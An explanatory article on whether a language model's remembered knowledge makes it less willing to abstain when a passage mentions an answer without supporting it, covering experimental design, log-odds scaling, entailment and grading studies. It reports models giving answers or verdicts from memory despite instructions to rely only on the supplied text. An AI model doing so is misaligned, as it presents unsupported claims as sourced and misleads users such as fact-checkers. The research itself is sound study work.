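# How knowing an answer affects a language model's willingness to abstain when a passage mentions it without supporting it

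## What the effect is and how it can be measured

People often give a language model a document, such as a report, a contract or a few search results, and ask it to answer a question using only that document. If the document does not support an answer, the model should decline to give one. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 sets of questions and found that they do this unreliably. A narrower question is whether a model declines even less often when it already knows the answer from training and the document mentions that answer without supporting it.

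Suppose a user asks "Who wrote Frankenstein?" and tells the model to use only this passage: "Mary Shelley travelled to Geneva in 1816." Almost any current model can name the author without a passage. Researchers call this *parametric knowledge*, meaning what a model learned in training and can state without being given a text. The name refers to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers check for this knowledge with a *closed-book test*, in which they ask the question with no passage. The passage here *mentions* the answer, because it contains the words "Mary Shelley", but does not *support* it. A passage supports an answer if a reader with no other knowledge of the matter could establish the answer from it, and such a reader would learn from this one only that someone named Mary Shelley travelled to Geneva in 1816. The model should therefore *abstain*, for instance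 by replying that the passage does not name the author.

Models often receive passages like this one through *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model with the question. Search software ranks passages by their resemblance to the question, so a passage about the right people and places ranks high even if it doesn't state the answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, point out that a search tool returns its best few passages even when nothing in its index answers the query, so the model receives passages without the answer in the same form as passages that contain it.

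### When answering from memory is an error

When a passage mentions Mary Shelley without establishing that she wrote *Frankenstein*, whether a model should still name her as the author depends on what the user wants. Under a *truth standard*, an answer is good if it is true. A student who only wants the author's name, and pasted in the passage because it was handy, is better off with "Mary Shelley" than with a remark about the limits of the passage. Under a *support standard*, an answer is good only if the passage establishes it. This is the standard that matters to a fact-checker asking whether a citation backs a claim, or a lawyer asking what a letter proves. For them, "Mary Shelley" is an error even though it is true, because they will take it as something the passage shows. They also cannot distinguish it from a reply in which the model's memory was wrong.

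*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on abstention, defines separate functions for how answerable a query is, which includes whether the context suffices, and how confident the model is in its output. A third function covers human values. A system should abstain fully if either of the first two is zero. In the Frankenstein case, confidence is close to its maximum, but answerability from the passage is zero.

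The results of Chandradevan and colleagues mean different things under different standards. For each question, they deleted every passage that could answer it from a search index of 21 million Wikipedia passages, so a correct answer could come only from memory. On questions that people had typed into Google, Claude Opus 5.5 abstained 0.4% of the time, answered correctly 41.6% of the time, and was wrong or hedged 52.9% of the time. The last figure is somewhat too high because the scoring matched strings and missed some correct answers. Nobody had told Opus to rely on the search results, so the 41.6% were successes by the truth standard, though they came with many errors. The researchers then added a system prompt telling it to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence. Opus abstained on 21.4% of questions and still gave the correct answer from memory on 22.2%, which counted as failures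 under that instruction.

In an experiment on the effect, the prompt must explicitly instruct the model to answer only when the passage supports the answer. Without that instruction, a model that answers from memory is not violating its instructions.

### Four cells

There are four conditions to compare, depending on whether the model knows the answer and whether the passage mentions it. The passage doesn't support the answer in any of them, so the correct response is always to abstain.

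| | Passage does not mention the answer | Passage mentions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Model does not know the answer** | An obscure novel; a passage about somebody other than its author | The same novel; a passage in which its author travels to Geneva |
| **Model knows the answer** | *Frankenstein*; "Claire Clairmont travelled to Geneva in 1816" | *Frankenstein*; "Mary Shelley travelled to Geneva in 1816" |

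Knowledge alone may lower abstention, because the model can answer from memory whatever the passage contains. Mention alone may lower it too, because a model that has never heard of the novel can still pick the only name in sight. *Interference* is the extra fall in abstention when the answer is both known and mentioned, beyond what each causes alone. Writing *A* for the abstention rate in a cell:

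interference = (*A* known, not mentioned − *A* known, mentioned) − (*A* unknown, not mentioned − *A* unknown, mentioned)

The first bracket is the fall in abstention that a mention produces on questions the model knows, and the second is the fall on questions it does not know. In terms of answering rates *p* (one minus the abstention rate), the difference between the two is *p*11 − *p*10 − *p*01 + *p*00, where the first digit stands for knowledge and the second for mention. Medical statisticians use this formula to check whether two drugs together do more than the sum of their separate effects, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* presents it for that purpose.

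Comparing only two of the four conditions (answer known or unknown, mentioned or not mentioned) cannot show interference. Suppose a model answers 50% of the time when it knows the answer and the passage mentions it, and 18% when it knows the answer and the passage does not. The 32-point gap may only reflect a habit of copying names from passages, in which case the same gap would appear when the model doesn't know the answer. Comparing known with unknown answers when the passage mentions both has a similar problem, because the model may simply be answering from memory, as it would with any passage. Most published experiments test only some of the four conditions, so they usually cannot rule out one of these explanations.

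The cells without a mention still need a passage, because an empty context would mix the effect of the mention with the effect of having any passage at all. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites experiments by Cheng and colleagues in which placing a passage before a question made six models disregard an answer they had from training in over 60% of cases, even when the passage was irrelevant. The control passage should also be on topic. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) built suitable controls for a different experiment. They took the documents that a keyword search ranked highest for each question, kept those containing neither the right answer nor the model's earlier wrong answer, and trimmed them to within 10% of the length of the passages that did contain the answer.

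Pagadala and colleagues gave models on-topic passages that lacked the answer. Gemma-4-31B abstained in 57.8% of replies and Nemotron-3-Nano in 0.6%, pooled over prompts with and without a suggested wrong answer. A model that almost never abstains can hardly abstain less, so finding zero interference in it would mean very little.

### The result depends on the scale

The formula above subtracts percentages, which can create interference by itself. The usual alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of answering divided by the chance of abstaining. Suppose the log-odds of answering are −3 (about one answer to twenty abstentions) when the answer is neither known nor mentioned, and that knowledge and mention each add 1.5, regardless of the other. The log-odds are then −3 with neither, −1.5 with either one alone and 0 with both, which correspond to answering rates of 4.7%, 18.2%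 and 50%. Adding percentage points predicts a rate of 18.2 + 18.2 − 4.7 = 31.7% when both are present. The actual rate is 18 points higher, even though knowledge and mention don't interact in log-odds.

The cause is the shape of the curve that turns log-odds into percentages, which is flat near 0% and 100% and steep in the middle. A push of 1.5 from the bottom moves the rate by about 14 points, and the same push from 18.2% moves it by 32. It follows that the measured interference depends on where the baseline lies, as the same two pushes show from three starting points:

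| Baseline log-odds | Neither | Known only | Mentioned only | Both | Interference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 50.0% | +18.3 |
| −1.5 | 18.2% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 81.8% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 95.3% | −18.3 |

Comparing ratios leads to yet another conclusion. In the first row, knowledge and mention each multiply the answering rate by 3.85, which predicts a rate of 70% when both are present, so 50% is lower than expected on this measure.

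Psychologists have known about this problem since at least Loftus (1978), who argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that response probabilities matter only for what they reveal about an underlying quantity, and that conclusions about interactions need an explicit assumption linking the two. Rohrer and Arslan (2021), in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, give the example of a simulated company whose mentoring scheme cuts the share of staff who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The scheme's effect is much larger for on-site workers in percentage points, but larger for remote workers in log-odds. The choice of scale also matters in real data on the truth effect, which is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have met it before. Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements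 and the truth effect*, found that this effect is usually largest for ambiguous statements when measured in percentages, but can be constant across all statements on a probit scale, which is similar to log-odds.

The right scale depends on the claim. Someone who runs a document service cares how many unsupported answers reach users, so 50% against an expected 31.7% is a real excess for them, whatever produced it. The claim that knowing an answer changes what a model does with a mention is stronger, and it should hold in log-odds as well. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, a follow-up to Loftus's work, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) explain that a change of scale can remove only interactions that do not cross over. If a mention raised answering on known questions and lowered it on unknown ones, no change of scale would remove the interaction. Without a crossover,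 researchers should at least report all four raw rates, so that readers can calculate the effect on either scale.

### What a closed-book test shows

Sorting questions into known and unknown is difficult because a correct closed-book answer may be a guess from surface cues. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", which it could guess from the sound of the name. They re-examined 1,209 facts that earlier work had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. They judged that 510 of the completions probably relied on such cues and that 365 of the facts were too obscure for the model to have memorised.

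Repeating a question helps rule out lucky guesses. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, count a question as reliably solved only if the model gets it right in every run. But a guess based on a Swedish-sounding name will be the same each time. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, use a test that is harder to pass by such guessing. They ask four questions about each fact, two in each direction (for example, where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club). They sample eight replies to each question and count the fact as known only if most of the gradable replies to all four are correct.

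A model may also fail a closed-book test on a fact it has stored. Calderon and colleagues also gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to each fact and asked them to continue it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro could supply 95–98% of the facts this way, yet without a reasoning step they failed the four-question test on roughly a quarter to a third. The models found questions in the reverse direction harder to answer unaided, but most found them no harder when the questions were multiple choice. A model can evidently recognise an answer that it cannot produce. This complicates the cell in which the answer is unknown but mentioned, because the model may recognise the answer when it sees the name in the passage. It would then answer more often, and the measured interference would shrink. Using invented novels with invented authors would avoid this, since no model can have stored anything about them.

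However, known facts tend to concern famous things, and invented authors widen this difference in fame because they are completely obscure. Calderon and colleagues found that, among facts Gemini-3-Pro had stored, it could recall 84.6% of those from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 63.3% of those from the least-viewed fifth. If models answer more readily about famous people for some reason other than knowledge, the difference will look like an effect of knowledge. Matching the questions on page views partly addresses this problem. Another way is to compare a model that knows an answer with one that does not, on the same question, but then any other difference between the two models could affect the result.

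### Counting mentions and abstentions

Most experiments find mentions by searching the passage for the answer's exact words. This search would miss the answer "Mary Shelley" in a passage that reads "Percy Shelley's wife published *Frankenstein* anonymously in 1818", although the passage supports that answer in paraphrase and a model could correctly answer from it. Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that their own controls could likewise support an inference to the answer without containing the answer string.

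Abstentions are just as easy to miscount. *UniKnow* (2025) counts them with a fixed list of nineteen words and phrases, including "unknown", "unclear", "debate" and "irrelevant". Such a list can work when the prompt prescribes the wording of the reply, but it can fail when replies are free-form. "The passage does not name the author" contains none of the nineteen and would count as an answer, while "Mary Shelley, though her authorship was once a matter of debate" would count as an abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues used a second language model as the judge, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. That agreement is good enough to rank models but coarse for measuring a difference of differences that may be only a few points, especially if the judge errs more in some cells than in others.

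Scoring errors may be uneven because some replies combine an abstention with an answer. For example, a model may say that the passage does not name the author but that it was Mary Shelley. Wen and colleagues class such replies as partial abstention. A model can rarely give one unless it has an answer to offer, so counting them as answers or as abstentions changes the results for questions whose answers the model knows and barely affects the rest. These replies arguably meet the support standard in full, since they report the gap in the passage and keep the remembered fact separate. They should be reported as their own category.

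A model can also switch between abstaining and answering by chance. In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) ran small models twice on the same questions about social stereotypes, changing only the random seed, and counted how often a refusal in one run became a stereotyped answer in the other. The rate was under 1% for two models and 27% for the least stable one. Researchers who follow single questions from one experimental condition to another need to measure this rate for their own model before they attribute a switch to the change in condition.

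### The wording of the way out

Models abstain more or less often depending on how the prompt offers the option. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems with a definite true or false answer, then added "Unknown" as a third choice. Accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. In the worst case, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two problem sets. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions in science, medicine and other subjects made hardly any difference. The word itself did not matter much, since replacing "Unknown" with a synonym, or with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed how often models picked the extra option by at most 6.2 points.

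Ling and colleagues then took the problems on which the models had abstained and removed the "Unknown" option. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that they could have answered all along. That conclusion is a little too strong, because guessing alone would get 50% right. A model that could solve about a third of these problems and guessed at the rest would score about 66%, so much of the abstention may have been warranted. Still, an answering rate measured with an explicit "Unknown" option is not comparable to one measured without it.

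Instructions have effects of similar size. Kim and Jung removed the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and told the models that they would lose a point for a wrong choice and nothing for abstaining. Gemini-3.0-Flash chose a wrong option 31.2% of the time on questions it had solved in every earlier run. When the prompt also told it to abstain if no listed option was valid, the rate dropped to 9.1%. Halving or doubling the penalty changed that figure by about one percentage point. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced failed search results with a short notice that the search had found nothing reliable, and Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 34.2% of the Google questions. Adding a sentence to the notice that suggested a different query or the answer "unknown" raised the rate to 69.6%.

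That one sentence shifts the log-odds by about 1.5, the distance between neighbouring rows of the table of baselines above. Two laboratories could test the same model on the same questions, with prompts that differ by one sentence, and one could report 18 points of interference while the other reports none.

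## Judging whether a text supports a claim the model already believes

To abstain correctly on the passage about Mary Shelley in Geneva, a model has to recognise that the passage does not establish who wrote *Frankenstein*. Researchers can test this recognition separately by writing the answer as a statement, showing it to the model with a text, and asking whether the statement follows from the text. This task is called *natural language inference*. The text is the *premise*, the statement is the *hypothesis*, and the premise *entails* the hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is true. "Mary Shelley travelled to Geneva" does not entail "Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein*". A model that says it does makes almost the same mistake as a model that names the author when it should abstain.

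### Remembered statements

*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, all weak by present standards. The models wrongly said that a text supported a hypothesis about twice as often when they remembered the hypothesis as true. With only a description of the task, LLaMA and PaLM barely beat random guessing, so the researchers put four worked examples into every prompt.

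Most of the experiments used Levy/Holt, a dataset of pairs of short sentences, each with a premise and a hypothesis. The test set had 1,784 pairs, and the premise entailed the hypothesis in half of them. Each sentence joins two names or nouns with one verb phrase, and the same two appear in both sentences of a pair. The entailments hold in only one direction, as when "defeat" entails "play" but not the reverse. The models chose between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the researchers counted both neutral and contradiction as "no".

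McKenna and colleagues tested what a model already believed by showing it the hypothesis alone and asking whether it was true, false or unknown. They called a hypothesis *attested* if the model answered that it was true. As in other closed-book tests, a model may call "Geysers are found in New Zealand" true because it has read so or because it sounds likely. The results were similar when the researchers repeated one analysis with a majority vote of the three models instead of each model's own answer. The vote removes the quirks of single models, but not a plausible guess that all three share.

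One pair from the data has the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The premise entails the hypothesis, but a model that says so may be relying on the premise or on what it remembers about George Bush. To distinguish the two, McKenna and colleagues replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one from elsewhere in the data, which gave "George Bush resided in Texas". Someone can live in Texas without being a politician, so the correct reply is now "no". The hypothesis has not changed, so a model that relies on memory should still reply that the premise entails it.

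With random premises, LLaMA wrongly output "entailment" 1.9 times as often for attested hypotheses as for others, PaLM 2.0 times and GPT-3.5 2.2 times (41.3% compared with 18.8%). McKenna and colleagues call this *attestation bias*, and it resembles the belief bias that psychologists find in human reasoning. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so the bias does not depend on the further training that turns such a model into an assistant.

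Some of the replies counted as wrong were not errors. When the researchers inspected the random premises by hand, 9.6% entailed the hypothesis by chance, and another 3.8% were undecidable. These pairs inflate both of GPT-3.5's rates, but they could explain the 22.5-point difference only if they were heavily concentrated among the attested hypotheses, and nothing suggests that they were.

When McKenna and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the statements were hypothetical and that it should ignore whether they were true, the model became slightly less likely to answer "entailment", but its bias toward attested hypotheses stayed about the same size. Its rate of wrong "entailment" answers fell only to 39.0% for attested hypotheses and 17.6% for others. The difference between the two in log-odds was 1.11 without the instruction and 1.10 with it.

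The researchers also tested memory by changing the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment holds whatever names are used, so they rewrote both sentences with placeholders ("location X", "food Y"), with rare names, or with common ones ("Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith"). GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the true entailments with the original names, 75.7% with placeholders, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common names. Switching from the original names to common ones lowered LLaMA's score from 68.4% to 53.7% and PaLM's from 76.2% to 52.4%. The models must therefore have relied on something other than the verbs for many of their correct replies to the original sentences.

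McKenna and colleagues conclude that the models use names as an index for looking up stored statements. They also think that seeing a lot of text about a name in training hinders new inferences about it, which would explain why the models did worse with common names than with rare ones. A simpler possibility is that a model that knows a good deal about Helsinki may reject the pair because it can tell that Helsinki does not export apples by the ton. On either account, the model's knowledge is affecting a judgement that should depend only on the two sentences. The effect was less regular on RTE-1, an older collection with longer and more varied sentences, where LLaMA recognised more entailments with placeholders than with the original names.

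### Word frequency as a rival cause

The same three models had another habit unrelated to remembering facts. They tended to reply "entailment" when the verb phrase in the premise was rarer than the one in the hypothesis. For example, "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", and "contains" is much more common than "consists chiefly of". Although this rule doesn't take into account what the sentences mean, it often works because specific words are rarer than general ones, and specific statements often entail general ones, as "she sprinted" entails "she ran".

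To measure this *relative frequency bias*, McKenna and colleagues looked up the phrases in Google's counts of words in books and discarded pairs with similar frequencies, which made up a third of the total. They again used random premises and replaced names with placeholders, so that the models had almost nothing to recall. GPT-3.5 classified only two hypotheses as attested. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM still gave the wrong reply 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as often, respectively, when the premise had the rarer phrase as when it had the more common one.

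This habit could account for some of the apparent attestation bias. A statement with a general verb is easier to make true, so it is more likely to be a known fact. "Whiskey contains alcohol" is common knowledge, for example, but "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" is false for most bottles. The verbs in attested hypotheses are therefore probably more common on average. The comparison of attested with other hypotheses did not control for verb frequency, so part of the ratio of about two may come from the verbs. The experiment with changed names avoids this problem because it leaves every verb unchanged, so verb frequency cannot explain why GPT-3.5 recognised fewer entailments about Helsinki than about India.

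McKenna and colleagues divided the pairs into those where relying on memory gives the right answer and those where it gives the wrong one. For example, "Google owns YouTube" and "Google bought YouTube" would fall in the second group, because the first doesn't entail the second (a company can own something it built), but the second is a well-known fact. On a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect performance 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. When placeholders replaced the names, it scored 67.1 and 18.8. No model can remember a fact about a placeholder, so the remaining 48-point gap must come from something else, such as verb frequency or harder sentences. For LLaMA the gap shrank from 57 points to 18, and for PaLM from 48 to 12. Memory mattered in all three models, but for GPT-3.5 the original 74-point gap greatly overstates its effect.

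Somewhat newer models show the same frequency bias. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, tested two sizes of Llama 3, a Mistral model and a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. All four scored 8 to 14 points lower on Levy/Holt pairs that go against the frequency pattern than on pairs that fit it, and the largest, Llama 3 70B, had the widest gap. Further training on one collection of entailment examples improved their scores on the pairs that fit the pattern and widened the gap to between 16 and 25 points, probably because a model can get many training examples right by learning the pattern. In WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words from specific to general, they found that general verbs such as "talk" are on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs beneath them, such as "whisper".

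### Models that grade answers

Researchers now often use language models to grade the output of other models. The grading model, or judge, receives a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and must determine whether the candidate agrees with the reference, regardless of whether the reference is true. This is a support judgement with the reference answer as a very short premise, and a judge that relies on its own knowledge will grade some answers incorrectly.

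Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, found the problem while using an existing question set that relied on such a judge. They had GPT-4o grade 50 free-form answers and compared its verdicts with human graders' verdicts. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home without seeing a dentist. The passage said you can, and recommended sandpaper, chewing gum and a few drops of motor oil. The reference answer was "Yes". The candidate answer repeated the passage, including its claim that home treatment works, and GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous and wrong.

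GPT-4o agreed with the human graders at a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders agreed with each other at 0.90. On 50 answers this is a small difference. If about half of the answers were correct, 0.79 corresponds to roughly five disagreements and 0.90 to two or three. Sun and colleagues read the disagreements and report that GPT-4o leaned towards its own knowledge, but they do not say in how many cases, so the experiment gives an example of the bias but no estimate of its size. Even the example is ambiguous, because a model trained to avoid harm might refuse to approve of motor oil for reasons other than its beliefs about teeth.

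Their main experiment was larger and used reading passages. They first identified beliefs held by each of six models, counting a belief only if the model kept to it across differently worded prompts and rejected the contrary. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For example, a model that attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a boulder might read an absurd passage saying that aliens made them at a dance party. The prompt told the model to ignore its beliefs and choose the answer given in the passage. All six models did worse when the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, had the largest drop between agreeing and absurd passages, about 31 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that stronger models may therefore be more biased as judges, but they did not test GPT-5.2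 in that role.

A larger experiment on judges suggests the opposite. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on answers to questions from four collections. They replaced the reference answer with a wrong one of the same kind. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for example, they changed the reference from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Joyce John II", who is not a footballer. The judge should then accept a candidate sentence that names John and reject one that names Buffon. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell with a random replacement instead of the original reference.

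| Judge | Google questions | Science | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Lee and colleagues also took questions on which a judge's own closed-book answer differed from the reference, and used the judge's answer as the new reference. Accuracy barely fell, so the judges could follow an altered reference when they believed it, and their earlier errors were not simply a failure to compare two names. The earlier falls in accuracy were also larger when the replacement was a famous person, and smaller on questions about fast-changing facts, which models are less likely to know firmly.

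Size alone did not help, since Qwen-3-30B did worse than its 4B counterpart. The versions of Qwen and GPT that reason before replying did much better. But when Lee and colleagues prompted GPT-4o, an older model, to think step by step, its drop on the science questions grew from 48.7 points to 66.2. A more direct instruction reduced the drop to 34.1 points.

In these experiments, accuracy fell most when the candidate matched the replaced reference and the judge rejected it anyway. The judge gives this false "unsupported" because it disbelieves the statement. A model that fails to abstain makes the opposite error, a false "supported", because it believes the statement. The experiments test for this second error when the candidate gives the true answer and the replaced reference contradicts it. GPT-5 was right at least 95% of the time with replaced references, and half of those cases were of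 this kind, so it must have rejected at least 90% of the true answers that the reference did not support. That is encouraging, but a short reference that names someone else conflicts with the true answer very clearly, and a long passage that merely fails to establish the answer is much easier to misread.

### Verdicts without the evidence

Fact-checking gives the model longer texts and an explicit option to abstain. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (November 2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues tested models on 300 real claims from AVeriTeC, where human annotators recorded the evidence for and against each claim. The models could judge a claim supported, refuted or subject to conflicting evidence, or reply that they did not have enough information. The researchers instructed them to use only the supplied passages and not to fill gaps with memorised knowledge.

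In one condition, the researchers withheld the annotated evidence and paired each claim with passages that annotators had written for other claims, chosen because they shared words with the claim being tested. The expected reply was "not enough information". Qwen 3.5 9B still gave a verdict on 43 of the 300 claims (14%), and Qwen 3.5 27B did so on 21 (7%).

Pavlíček and colleagues do not count all of these verdicts as errors. A passage written for another claim may happen to bear on this one and so justify the verdict. The model may also have answered from memory, which the prompt forbids but which often produces the right label. The human label matched 27 of the smaller model's 43 verdicts and 17 of the larger model's 21. Guesses would have matched much less often, because only 35% of the claims in the sample were supported and 35% refuted. Either useful passages or memory could explain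 this result, and the design cannot separate them. Asking the models for a verdict on each claim with no passages at all would have helped. If the 43 verdicts fell mostly on claims that the smaller model could already judge, memory would be the more likely source.

Requiring quotations did not solve the problem. The researchers also tested a procedure they call a Tribunal, in which two model calls propose quotations for or against the claim, a separate call decides what each quotation establishes, and ordinary code derives the verdict. With the 9B model in every role, the procedure reached verdicts on 38 claims without the evidence, only five fewer than that model alone. Some of these verdicts were clear misreadings. For the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the procedure returned "refuted" after quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365, which has only the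 number in common with the claim. Still, 28 of the 38 verdicts matched the human label, and Pavlíček and colleagues infer that the passages often did bear on the claims. Attestation bias is another possible explanation, since a model that already believes a claim is false may read a loosely related quotation as a refutation.

The larger model was more inclined in general to reply "not enough information", so its lower rate is not evidence that it kept its knowledge out of the judgement. With the evidence supplied, it gave that reply on 151 claims, including 59 of the 105 that annotators had marked as supported. The smaller model gave it on 93 claims. One of the 59 claims named two men who had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The passage described the attack and the jail sentence but did not name the men. The annotators and the 9B model accepted this as support,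 while the 27B model did not. The 27B model was right about the names by the definition of support used here. A model may therefore be marked wrong for applying the standard more strictly than the annotators did.

### What models remember about checked claims

Memory could explain the verdicts models give without evidence only if they remember how such claims turned out. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, tested this on 2,554 claims from the same collection. They asked Qwen3-14B whether each claim was true or false without giving it any evidence, then asked again after replacing the names of people, places and dates with labels. McKenna and colleagues' placeholder experiment made the same kind of replacement, but also gave the model a premise.

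The model recognised 42.1% of the true claims with the names in place and 13.1% with the names masked. One claim said that Russia had developed a vaccine against COVID-19. The masking software mistook COVID-19 for a person, so the masked claim said that a certain place had developed a vaccine to fight a certain person, and the model went from complete confidence in the claim to complete rejection. Overall accuracy fell only from 71.0% to 67.8%, because the model rejected more claims of every kind after masking and 68% of the claims were false. Phi-4, a model of similar size from a different developer, recognised 27.7% of the true claims before masking and 3.9% after.

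Lu and Setiawan caution that masking removes information as well as cues to memory, since a claim about an unnamed country and an unnamed disease is harder for anyone to judge. To estimate the effect of this lost information, they ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. It could not have memorized the outcomes of those claims, so any drop would have to come from lost information. Instead, the share of true claims it accepted rose from 39.4% before masking to 68.6% after, and the researchers attribute most of Qwen's drop to the loss of memory cues.

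GPT-2 XL is a weaker control than it looks. It was right on 60.6% of the claims, fewer than if it had called every claim false, and masking names has little effect on a model that makes so little use of them. A capable model with no memory of the event could still reason that Russia is likelier than most countries to develop a vaccine, and masking would prevent that too. Lu and Setiawan did check that Qwen was not simply drifting towards "false". Its confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, while GPT-2 XL's shifted almost equally on both. Qwen was therefore using the names to help tell true claims from false ones, but the check does not show how much it relied on remembered outcomes rather than general knowledge of the world.

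The distinction matters little for a judgement about support, since neither source is in the passage. In another experiment, Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B only the evidence that they could date to before each claim. For 1,361 claims there was no such evidence, so the model received none, and it still labelled 74.6% of them correctly. It had to choose between supported and refuted, so these replies are not failures to abstain, but they show how often a fact-checking system can return the expected label without evidence.

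### From a false "supported" to a failure to abstain

These experiments make it fairly certain that a model's knowledge can affect its judgement of what a text supports, even when it is told not to use that knowledge. They are weaker evidence of how much this happens in the best current models. The clearest false "supported" replies come from 2023, and GPT-5's results as a judge suggest that the simplest version of the problem has shrunk considerably.

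A false "supported" also differs somewhat from a failure to abstain. In a judgement task the model only has to recognise a statement given in the prompt, while in question answering it has to produce the answer itself. Calderon and colleagues found that models recognise facts they cannot recall, which suggests that knowledge could interfere with more judgements than answers. A judgement task also requires the model to choose a label, whereas a model answering a question can say that the passage does not give the answer and then give it anyway.

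The larger gap is that none of these studies compares passages that mention the people or things in a claim with passages that don't. In Levy/Holt, the two names in the hypothesis, such as "George Bush" and "Texas", always appear in the premise too, and when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names, they did so in both sentences. Their random-premise results therefore cover only the column of the four-cell table in which the passage contains the names. GPT-3.5 wrongly replied "entailment" 41.3% of the time when it knew the hypothesis and 18.8% when it did not, but there are no matching rates for premises that lack the names. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, the passages shared words with the claims to varying degrees, but the analysis did not separate passages by whether they named the people or things in the claim. Lu and Setiawan's masking test used no passages.

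Researchers could easily add the missing condition by keeping the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas" and changing the names only in the premise, to "Al Gore resided in Tennessee". If a model still replied "entailment" 22.5 points more often for hypotheses it knew, its knowledge would be causing the bias even when the premise didn't mention the names in the hypothesis. If the difference shrank or disappeared, the bias would depend at least partly on the premise mentioning those names, as interference requires.

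## A wrong remembered answer that also appears in the document

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) compared question answering with documents that contain a model's wrong remembered answer and documents that don't. The experiments on entailment did not make this comparison. A model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if the document happened to contain it. They named this effect *parametric bias* and proposed "a type of confirmation bias" as the explanation.

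### Collecting conflicts from real documents

Earlier researchers had mostly written false documents to contradict a model's correct answers. Kortukov and colleagues wanted to study the situation RAG is meant for, in which the model is wrong and a genuine document can correct it. For example, when asked what disease Nikola Tesla contracted in 1873, the model answers malaria from memory, but the correct answer in the document is cholera.

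They began by asking each question closed-book and recording the answer. They then discarded every question without a real conflict. A small language model trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing identified the correct answers, and an entailment model identified answers that the document supported anyway, such as ones that were true but too broad. Finally, they asked the remaining questions again with the document, which always contained the right answer. There were three possible outcomes:

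- **Correct update:** the model gave the right answer.
- **Retained answer:** the model repeated its wrong closed-book answer.
- **Incorrect update:** the model gave some other wrong answer.

When the researchers skipped the filtering and compared answers by exact wording, Llama2-7B seemed to retain between 2.1% and 9.2% of its answers, depending on the question set. With the filtering, the range was 0.4% to 3.4%. Exact matching counts "three" and "3" as conflicting answers even though they mean the same thing.

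In the main results, which cover six question sets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B retained a wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of conflicts. These three open models are old and weak by present standards. GPT-3.5, tested separately, stayed in that range on five of the sets but reached 12.0% on TriviaQA. *ClashEval* (2024) found that six other models or versions kept their own answer 4% to 7% of the time when only the document was right.

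### When the document contains the remembered answer

Kortukov and colleagues read through the retained answers and noticed that many of them appeared in the document. One question asked who the main performer was at "this year's" Super Bowl halftime show. According to the document, Coldplay headlined, with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as special guests. The model kept its remembered answer, Beyoncé.

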